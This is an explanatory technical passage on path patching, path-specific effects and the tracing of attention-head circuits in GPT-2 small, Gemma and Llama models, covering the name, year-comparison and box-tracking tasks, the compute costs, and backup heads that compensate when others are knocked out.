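The last row of the table gives A two values at once, 0 for B and 2 for y. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized this idea to test any set of paths from the input to the output. When several parts of the graph use the same component's output, their method gives each part its own copy of that component and everything before it. It repeats this until no output is used in more than one place. The graph is then a tree, and each path through the original network starts at its own copy of the input.

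The toy network has four paths, so its expanded form has four inputs:

y(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = 2x₁ + (3 · 2x₂ + x₃) + x₄

x₁ feeds the path through A to y, x₂ the path through A and then B, x₃ the path through B alone, and x₄ the path straight to the output. If all four are 1, the result is 10, as in the original network. Setting only x₂ to 0 gives 4, the same as path patching from A to B. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to 0 gives 2, the same as activation patching A.

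In general, let G_T be the expanded network, with N paths p₁, …, p_N, and let P be the set of paths that a researcher believes to be important. The test is to compute

G_H(x_clean, x_corrupted) = G_T(x₁, …, x_N)

where

xᵢ = x_clean if pᵢ is in P, and x_corrupted otherwise.

If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay close to that of the clean run. For instance, someone might propose that only the path through A and then B matters in the toy network. Giving that path the clean input and the other three the corrupted one yields y = 6 instead of 10, so the hypothesis leaves out something. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also define a score for such gaps.)

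The way the researcher draws the graph determines which paths exist. A researcher who treats an attention layer as one node can make claims only about the whole layer, and must split it into heads to make claims about single heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also split activations by token position, or into the part that lies in a chosen subspace and the remainder. These splits don't change the network's output on any input, but they allow more specific hypotheses.

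All the unimportant paths get the same corrupted input, rather than a different one for each path, partly because models often spread a job over several components. Suppose three heads each copy the same name and a later component averages their outputs. If all three get the prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol, they all copy the same name, as they would in an ordinary run. If each gets a different prompt, the average is a blend of three names, which may never occur in an ordinary run and could cause odd behaviour later in the model.

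Corrupting paths with the same input also lets their effects cancel. If one path carries information forward and another erases it, the pair has no net effect, but corrupting the two with different prompts would make both look important. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that the paths might not cancel on other kinds of text, so the claim that they don't matter holds only for the dataset tested. Sharing an input also takes less compute, because the software can compute a repeated part of the network once and reuse the result.

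### Path-specific effects

This construction has a counterpart in causal inference. Pearl pointed out that holding the mediator fixed isolates a direct effect but can't isolate an indirect one, because no variable can be held fixed to block the direct link from cause to outcome. In the toy network, freezing B blocks the route through B and leaves the direct route from A to y. Freezing can't block that direct route because no component lies on it.

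The fourth run of path patching is the way around this. It restores A for the output while keeping the value of B that the corrupted A produced, which can be written as a nested expression:

y(A = 2, B = B(A = 0)) = 4

In Pearl's drug example, removing the headaches that the drug causes is different from removing all headaches, since patients also get them for other reasons. Similarly, path patching from A to B leaves B at 1 instead of 0 because B also reads x.

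A path-specific effect extends the nesting to any set of paths. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) gives the general rule that variables respond to the new value of the cause along the chosen paths and to its baseline value along all others. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) builds the expression backwards from the outcome. An input that reaches the outcome along an unchosen link keeps its baseline value. An input along a chosen link takes the new value if it comes directly from the cause. If it comes from a mediator, the same rule determines the mediator's value.

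Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that, for a deterministic model, their formula equals Pearl's path-specific effect. Pearl sends the new value along the paths he has selected for study, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues send the corrupted input along the paths that are unimportant under their hypothesis. Pearl's selected paths therefore correspond to their unimportant ones.

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) distinguishes interventions on nodes, edges and paths, with each type more general than the one before. Activation patching is a node intervention because all components that read the patched component's output get the same new value. The four-run procedure is an edge intervention on the sender because the components that read its output can get different values. Corrupting chosen paths from the input onwards is a path intervention.

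Statisticians can't always estimate path-specific effects, even with a correct causal diagram. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) attributes this to a "recanting witness", a variable that would have to respond to the new value of the cause along one path and to the old value along another. In the toy network, A is a recanting witness whenever a hypothesis includes the path through A and B but excludes the direct path from A to y. In a neural network, a researcher can get around this by computing A twice, once with each value of the cause.

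### Variants that hold other things fixed

Several recent studies use the name "path patching", or a closely related procedure, but freeze different parts of the model. Adding a third component to the toy network makes the differences visible:

C = A + B

y = A + B + C + x

On the clean input, C = 9 and y = 19. On the corrupted input, both are 0.

| Procedure | What it holds at clean values | Fall in y |
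|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of A | Nothing else | 16 |
| Path patching, A to C | B, while computing C's new value | 2 |
| Path patching without freezing, A to C | Nothing, while computing C's new value | 8 |
| Path patching, A to B | C's direct input from A | 12 |
| Isolating the single path from A through B to y | Everything off the path, including C | 6 |

Nguyen and colleagues used the version without freezing in their study of deductive reasoning. They corrupt the sender in a clean run, let all later components respond, and take the receiver's altered output. They then patch only this output into a second clean run. The score for a pair of heads is the average of

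(LD(clean) − LD(patched)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

so a higher score means that the receiver depends more on the sender. In the toy network, the corrupted A changes B from 7 to 1, which in turn changes C from 9 to 1. Patching this value of C lowers y by 8, although the direct link from A to C accounts for only 2.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate direct effects between two heads from effects that pass through other heads or MLP layers. The lines in their circuit diagrams therefore show that one head depends on another, perhaps through a long chain. They also point out that the receiver's influence on the output limits the score, which favours pairs with strong receivers. The frozen version shares this second weakness because it also measures the result at the logits. A sender could change a receiver completely and still get a low score if the receiver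 hardly affects the answer.

*The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of how hybrid language models retrieve information, uses a similar procedure for groups of heads. After making an edit, the researchers store the output of every head in one layer. They then inject only the changes in chosen heads' outputs into an unedited run, which excludes the edit's effects through other routes. In the model Nemotron-H, injecting the changes for all 32 heads in the layer had an effect of 1.48 logits. Injecting the changes for only the 24 heads outside a preselected group of eight had an effect of 0.22 logits. The researchers compared each group with random groups of the same size, to avoid reading too much into the fact that a large set of heads has some effect.

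#### Freezing attention patterns

Researchers can also freeze part of a head. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong option after reading a misleading passage. They found a few heads that copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3, restoring the clean attention pattern of the most important of these heads, while leaving its values unchanged, raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring the head's whole output.

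This left open what had changed the attention. Sun and colleagues made a second version of each passage that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person". They patched the outputs of earlier attention layers between the two versions, at the tokens of the answer options, and used two tests to see whether the effect went through the copying heads' attention:

- **Freezing.** Apply the earlier patch, but hold the copying heads' attention patterns at their unpatched values. If the effect disappears, it depended on those patterns.
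- **Replay.** Apply the earlier patch and record the attention patterns that result. Then insert only these patterns into a fresh run without the patch. If the effect returns, the patterns are enough to produce it.

In four models from different families, freezing suppressed much of the change in the answer, and replay reproduced much of it. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, because freezing could suppress the change by disturbing the heads, and replay could reproduce it even if other routes carried the same effect.

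Wang and colleagues freeze everything except the route they are studying. Sun and colleagues' freezing test does almost the reverse, blocking the route under study and leaving other heads free to respond. It freezes attention only from the final token, and the heads still copy values from the current run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that freezing attention weights separates every path through those weights from the paths through the values. It doesn't separate queries from keys, since both help determine the weights.

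#### Isolating a single path

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) object in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects) that earlier methods alter whole sets of paths that share an edge. In the larger toy network, path patching from A to B lowers y by 12. Half of that drop comes from B's direct path to the output, and half from its path through C, which is recomputed in the final run.

Their method follows one complete path from the input embedding to the logits and passes along only the change that belongs to it. For a path through components a, b and c, let x_a, x_b and x_c be their clean inputs, and f_a, f_b and f_c the functions they compute. With x′_a as the corrupted input to a, the changes are

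Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

Each component after the first on the path receives its clean input plus the change in the previous component's output, so no other route contributes. Path patching then adds the last component's change to the clean residual stream just before the logits. For the path through A and B in the toy network, A's output changes by −2 and B's by −6, so y falls by 6. To delete the path instead of corrupting it, Brunello and colleagues start with Δ_a = −f_a(x_a).

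The objection is correct about the sender and receiver procedure, but it doesn't apply to the path-copying construction, where giving a single copy of the input its corrupted value produces the same sequence of changes. Brunello and colleagues describe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' notion of a path as aligned with their own, and they add an efficient way to calculate the effect of one path and an automated search for the paths that matter.

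Finding which complete chain of steps produces an answer requires the extra precision of the narrower measurement. If the question is only whether one head uses another's output, it makes sense to include everything the receiving head then does with that output.

#### Checking what a study froze

Published descriptions don't always make the procedure clear. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses patching to decide which attention heads in a model to replace with cheaper ones, describes path patching as recording what one head sends to another on the corrupted input and substituting only that at the second head's input. It doesn't mention MLP layers. Taken literally, this means changing a single term in the residual stream:

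receiver's new input = clean residual stream − sender's clean output + sender's corrupted output

That would freeze the MLP layers along with the heads, so a route through an MLP layer would no longer count as direct. The same description calls the effect measured by activation patching "direct", although it also includes indirect effects. Comparing two path patching results requires knowing which components were frozen, whether the MLP layers were recomputed, and which of the receiver's inputs changed.

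### The cost of testing every pair

According to Brunello and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' method takes four forward passes for each edge. Testing many edges takes fewer passes per edge, because they can share runs. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every pair of heads. The frozen run is the same for all receivers of a given sender, since a single run can save what each receiver would have computed. Only the final run has to be repeated for each pair of sender and receiver.

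GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a head can act only on heads in later layers. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and 144 pairs of heads for each, which makes 9,504 pairs. Treating queries, keys and values as separate receivers triples this to 28,512. The number of runs for one pair of prompts is then:

| Step | Runs |
|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted runs | 2 |
| Frozen runs, one per sender | 144 |
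| Final runs, one per sender and receiver | 28,512 |
| **Total** | **28,658** |

The 144 direct effects on the output need no further full runs, because the frozen runs already contain the final residual stream. Averaging over 200 pairs of prompts brings the total to about 5.7 million runs, or more if each token position is a separate sender. Using four runs for every combination would take about four times as many runs.

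For a model with L layers of H heads, the number of head pairs is H² × L(L − 1) / 2, so it grows with the square of both. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 507,904 pairs even without separating queries, keys and values. Nguyen and colleagues avoided most of these tests by using activation patching to select important heads and then testing only pairs among those. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, so at each stage they only needed to test routes into receivers they had already found. If a group of receivers is patched together, each stage takes fewer than 300 runs per pair of prompts.

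There are far more complete paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP layer or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths, even before separating token positions. Calculating one path's effect takes little compute because it involves only the components on that path, but there are too many paths to test them all.

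Brunello and colleagues therefore build paths backwards from the logits and extend only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. The amount of computation still rises exponentially as the threshold falls. On a benchmark for finding circuits, their method with corrupted inputs did about as well as edge-by-edge patching on GPT-2 small in the name task, but much worse on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. They suspect their search covered too few of the larger model's edges.

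## How is a circuit traced back from the output?

To trace a circuit backwards, researchers start with the output as the receiver. They test every component as a sender, keep those with the largest direct effects, and make these the receivers in the next step. They can repeat this until they reach components that read the token embeddings directly. After each step, they study what the new components do, which suggests which token position and which input (query, key or value) to test next.

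The first two circuits described here, from 2022 and 2023, are in GPT-2 small. Researchers traced them by choosing each step based on the previous one. The third, from 2026, is in models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and researchers traced it using a procedure with fixed settings.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in four main steps. They tested one attention head at a time as the sender, and their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names.

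| Step | Position of the sender | Receiver | Heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final token | Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (for the right answer); 10.7, 11.10 (against it) |
| 2 | Final token | Queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| 3 | Second "John" | Values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| 4 | "went" | Keys of 5.5 and 6.9 | 2.2, 4.11 |

#### Step 1: heads that write to the logits

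Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while corrupting 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Path patching can show that a head matters to the output, but not what it does. Wang and colleagues noticed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Over 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

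Wang and colleagues also tested whether these three heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

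Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' output, the heads scored 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head. The researchers named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general explanation. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model predict "war". McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behaviour and still kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. This behaviour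 usually helps the model, but in the name task the right answer has already appeared in the sentence, so the head lowers its logit too.

#### Step 2: heads that steer the name movers

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John", Wang and colleagues next focused on the queries at the final token. They set aside the values, which only determine what a head copies, and the keys at the opening names. Those keys can't contain information about which name is repeated later, because GPT-2 can read only earlier tokens.

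Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through the queries. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

The experiments with swapped names and positions described earlier showed that these heads mainly signal where "John" first appeared and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Wang and colleagues used activation patching for those experiments because later name-copying heads respond to earlier ones, and path patching would have excluded that interaction.

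Wang and colleagues also patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John". The logit difference hardly changed, going from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the absolute position of the first "John", and they expect that it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences.

#### Step 3: heads that detect the repetition

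The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, yet they pass on information about where the first "John" was. Some earlier head must have written that information at the second "John". Wang and colleagues looked for such heads by patching the S-inhibition heads' values and found four, of two types.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, so Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. When a text contains the pattern A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

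To check these roles outside the name task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting that token.

A second check tested the position signal by patching in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal but very little of the signal about the name itself.

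No head had a significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries. Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) helped through the keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also acted through the keys, but their effect there was the opposite of their effect through the values.

The three extra heads were also harder to label. Head 5.8 put less than 0.1 of its attention on "went", and head 0.10 failed the random-token test, although it attends to the earlier occurrence when a name is repeated in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" versions of the other types and included them in the circuit.

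#### Step 4: heads that mark the previous word

An induction head can find "went" only if that position carries information that the previous word was "John". This information should be in the key, so Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads' keys at "went" and identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. Both attend mainly to the previous token, and they did so more strongly than any other head on the random sequences. Wang and colleagues also tested the induction heads' queries, because GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour through queries, but found no significant effect.

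From input to output, the complete circuit works as follows. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 mark "went" as the word after "John". The duplicate token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the final token, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The published circuit has 26 heads. Eight of them are backup heads, which take over the copying mainly when the name movers are switched off. Wang and colleagues list several checks they left out for lack of time, such as whether the duplicate token heads' weights copy position information. They also didn't work out how induction heads, known for predicting the next word, supply a position.

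### Later years in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues traced how the same model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Their corrupted sentences have 01 in place of 32. They tested the 12 MLP layers as well as the 144 heads, using the method that gives each path its own copy of the input.

MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. An MLP layer can't read other token positions, so attention heads have to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues looked for these heads by working back through the four MLPs, starting with the last.

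| Receiver | Routes from the receiver to the logits | Main senders |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 11 | 1 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | 2 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | 4 | MLP 8 and head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

(The second column counts only direct routes and those through later MLPs.)

#### Why MLP 10 needs two paths

MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11. To find out how much a sender matters to MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues therefore patched two paths at once:

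sender → MLP 10 → logits

sender → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits

Patching only the first path would have left MLP 11 receiving the output that MLP 10 computes from the clean sender. The result would have left out what the sender contributes through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. The sender's direct link to MLP 11 stays clean in both cases, so the experiment still isolates what passes through MLP 10.

Omitting the indirect paths would have made a fairly small difference for MLP 10 but a large one for MLP 8. Corrupting MLP 10's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 56%, and corrupting its path through MLP 11 lowered it by 16%. For MLP 8, corrupting the direct path lowered performance by 14%, and corrupting the paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. MLP 9 was in between, at 28% for the direct path and 32% for the indirect paths.

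#### What the components do

All the heads in the circuit attend from the final token to the last two digits of the start year. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring token was the start year. The heads therefore seem to pass the MLPs the year that the answer has to exceed.

The same calculation for MLPs 9 and 10 gave higher scores to years after the start year. For MLP 11, scores were higher for roughly the next 50 years, which would limit how long the event can last. For MLP 8, scores were no higher for later years, which fits the finding that it acts mostly through the other MLPs.

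Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also the induction heads of the name circuit. In the year sentence, the final "17" repeats the "17" in "1732", so an induction head would attend to "32", the token after the earlier "17". The same behavior could explain their role in both tasks.

Hanna and colleagues then split MLP 10 into its 3,072 neurons and patched each neuron's direct path to the logits. Most had almost no effect. No single neuron can do the whole comparison, because each one adds a fixed pattern of scores and the input changes only the strength of that pattern. But the summed contributions of the ten most important neurons roughly favoured years after the start year.

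#### Testing the circuit

Hanna and colleagues evaluated the circuit by giving it the original sentences and giving the rest of the model the corrupted ones. The probability difference between right and wrong endings was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the full model's score, although dividing 72.7% by the full model's 81.7% gives 89.0%.

They also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year by subtracting the probability of the year before it from the probability of the year after it. The circuit scored 8% and the full model 6%, so the circuit separates these two years slightly better.

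In the reverse test, the circuit got the corrupted sentences and everything else got the originals. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to wrong endings than to right ones, as expected if the circuit was responding to a start year ending in 01.

This first version of the circuit begins at the attention heads. Hanna and colleagues later traced the heads' values at the start year back to MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which connects the circuit to the token embeddings. The longer circuit scored 71.5%. In this test the heads' queries still came from the original sentences, so the score doesn't cover how the model computes those queries.

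The circuit also works for some related prompts. For sentences about something that "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is any two digits, the circuit alone recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. It recovered 88.9% for price ranges and 67.8% for a rising list of years. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the last figure to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit on some prompts where it produces the wrong answer. When a prompt gives the year something ended and the model has to predict the year it started, the answer should be an earlier year, but the model uses the same components to predict a later one.

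### Swapped boxes in Gemma and Llama

The third investigation builds on *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models keep track of objects. The researchers gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, then asked what was in one of them. Using path patching, they found four groups of heads that locate the right box and retrieve the object. In their prompts, nothing moves after the initial description.

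*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) added a change to the boxes' contents. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S, so the right answer for what R contains is "sock".

A model could solve this by updating its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or by keeping the original record and applying the swap only when it has to answer. Oh and Demberg call the second method retrieval conditioned rebinding. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B, Llama3.2-3B, Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-12B.

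#### Finding the positions first

Before testing individual heads, Oh and Demberg patched the whole residual stream at each layer and token position, using 300 examples. Information about the object went straight from the original mention of "sock" to the answer, while information about the boxes got there in several steps, through tokens after the swap instruction. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap instruction, which suggests that the model computes the boxes' new contents mainly when it answers.

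Tang, Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). They trained simple classifiers to read the contents of the boxes from the residual stream of CodeLlama-13B at the last token. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the classifiers predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 30% when they had to predict which box each object was in.

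#### Five greedy stages

For path patching, Oh and Demberg used 100 prompts and made corrupted versions by shuffling which object was in which box. They scored each sender by

(p(patched) − p(clean)) / p(clean)

where p is the probability of the right answer. A score of −0.2 means that the patch lowered this probability by a fifth. In each stage they scored all the heads and kept a fixed number with the most negative scores, which became the receivers for the next stage. The search is greedy because it takes the best heads at each stage and never reconsiders them.

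| Stage | Group | Receiver | Heads selected | Left after pruning in Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, answer retriever | Logits | 50 | 11 |
| 2 | B, dereferencer | Queries of group A | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | C, position updater | Values of group B | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | D, swap position transmitter | Queries of group C | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | E, binding anchor | Values of group D | 10 | 0 |

Query and value patching alternate because some groups find a position and others carry information from it.

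After the fifth stage, Oh and Demberg removed heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy. In Gemma2-9B this left 37 of 672 heads, or 38 if head 7 in layer 21 is counted twice because it is in both group A and group C.

No heads remained in group E. Oh and Demberg suggest that other heads may carry the group's information, or that the information is already in the residual stream, which their procedure leaves intact. Llama3.2-3B also had no heads left in the group, while Gemma3-12B had eight and Llama3.1-8B had one.

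#### Scores and controls

Oh and Demberg evaluated each circuit on 300 new examples, replacing the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with their averages. An answer counted as right if the correct object had the highest logit among the candidates. For comparison, they repeated the test with ten random sets of heads, each the same size as the circuit.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, random heads | Margin, full model | Margin, circuit |
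|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 8.87 | 2.76 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 17.83 | 14.10 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 4.72 | 3.70 |

The margin is the average difference between the correct object's logit and those of its competitors. In Gemma2-9B, the circuit kept 89% of the accuracy but less than a third of the margin. Accuracy does not measure this loss because it depends only on which object has the highest logit.

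The random sets of heads scored close to one in three, the score expected from guessing among three objects. This control is easy to beat, because randomly chosen heads are unlikely to form a connected route from the boxes to the answer.

In Llama3.2-3B, the circuit had a larger margin than the full model. Prakash and colleagues saw a similar effect when a circuit they had found in another model outperformed the whole of Llama-7B, and suspected that some of the excluded heads work against the right answer. Oh and Demberg's selection rule makes such exclusions more likely, since it keeps only heads whose corruption lowers the probability of the right answer. The same rule would have excluded heads 10.7 and 11.10 from the name circuit.

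#### Checking what the groups do

To test the groups' roles, Oh and Demberg copied attention patterns from a second prompt, in which the answer was the first object in the list instead of the second. If a group determines which position the model attends to, copying its pattern should make the model favour the first object in the original prompt, "rabbit". Copying group B's patterns in Gemma2-9B raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had different objects, but the answer was in the same position as in the original. Copying the patterns raised the logit of the second prompt's answer, "egg", by only 0.26. Group B therefore seems to select a position rather than carry the object itself.

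Oh and Demberg next asked how group B selects the position. They suspected that a box and its object share an internal label, and that a head finds the object by matching the label in its query to one in the keys. In Gemma2-9B, shifting either the queries or the keys from one label to another redirected the heads' attention. Shifting both cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads compare the query's label with those in the keys.

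In the Llama models, by contrast, shifting the queries had little effect, and shifting both the queries and the keys did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys alone. In Llama3.2-3B, group B did not have the same position-selecting role. The same five-stage search can therefore produce similar diagrams for models whose heads work differently.

The search also depends on having a suitable corrupted prompt. Tang and colleagues used path patching to find four groups of heads that handle instructions to put a new object in a box, but they could not find a specific circuit for removing an object. Removal is harder to study because the correct behaviour is to not predict something, and many natural corrupted prompts would remove an object that isn't there.

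### Automatic steps and human choices

In all three investigations, software did the patching and calculated the scores, but the researchers made most of the decisions that determined what the circuit would look like.

| Decision | Names (2022) | Years (2023) | Boxes (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible senders | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLP layers | Attention heads |
| Next receiver | Chosen after studying the latest heads | Each important MLP, from last to first | Five stages with fixed query or value inputs |
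| Cut-off | Largest effects; 2% for backup heads | Largest effects | 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads, then 1% pruning |
| Roles | Attention patterns and tests on random tokens | Attention patterns and effects on the logits | Adapted from an earlier circuit, then tested |

Wang and colleagues call their choice of eight backup heads arbitrary but say the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Oh and Demberg also chose their numbers, though these are easier to reproduce. Their approach follows that of Prakash and colleagues, who note that path patching ranks heads but gives no clear threshold for how many to include.

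The number of heads selected before pruning can affect the conclusions. Prakash and colleagues selected 90 heads in Llama-7B and pruned them to 72. In Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained further on arithmetic, they selected 200 and pruned them to 175. They concluded that the extra training had added components to the circuit. Some of the difference could come from the larger starting number, since pruning removed 20% of the selected heads in Llama-7B and 12.5% in Goat-7B.

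Another option is to try several numbers of heads. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did this for the heads that help Gemma-3-27B plan a rhyme. Path patching through five heads had 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream, but ten or fifteen heads worked less well. The researchers would have missed this peak if they had preset a number such as 50. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, ranked 1,152 heads on one set of prompt pairs and, as a further safeguard, tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads on a separate set.

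Researchers can agree on which heads matter but disagree about what they do. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used activation patching to recover the three name movers and head 10.7, but it calls 10.7 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues rechecked a head in another model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

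Haklay and colleagues also built an AI agent to work out the roles of heads in published circuits. It seemed to do about as well as the human researchers, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could already list the heads of the name circuit and their roles from memory. The agent's accuracy dropped when the researchers heavily scrambled the results of its experiments, so it did use them to some extent.

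*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) largely avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The best agent chose the right one of five broad role labels for 79% of components. The agents' written descriptions of what each component does were less reliable, with a top average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses from what they observed, but often tested them with incomplete plans or code that failed to run.

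## What if other components compensate or interact?

Researchers trace a circuit by ranking components on how much the output changes when they patch each one. The ranking is reliable only if a component's effect stays about the same whatever the rest of the model is doing. But a second component may carry the same information, or may change its own output when the first is patched. The effect of a single patch can then be much smaller or larger than what the component contributes on an ordinary run, or even have the opposite sign.

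### OR and AND

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain the problem. Suppose C reads components A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

| Experiment | A | B | C as OR | C as AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
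| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the OR gate, corrupting A alone changes nothing because B is still clean, while restoring A alone brings back the whole output. With the AND gate, corrupting A alone destroys the output, while restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still corrupted. A researcher using only noising would miss both inputs of the OR gate, and one using only denoising would miss both inputs of the AND gate.

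In patching, "necessary" and "sufficient" therefore describe a component only relative to the state of everything else, which is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. The OR gate needs at least one of its inputs, but neither is necessary while the other is intact, so a noising result of zero doesn't show that a component is unused. The inputs of the AND gate are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone.

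### The backup name movers

In the circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John".

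Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

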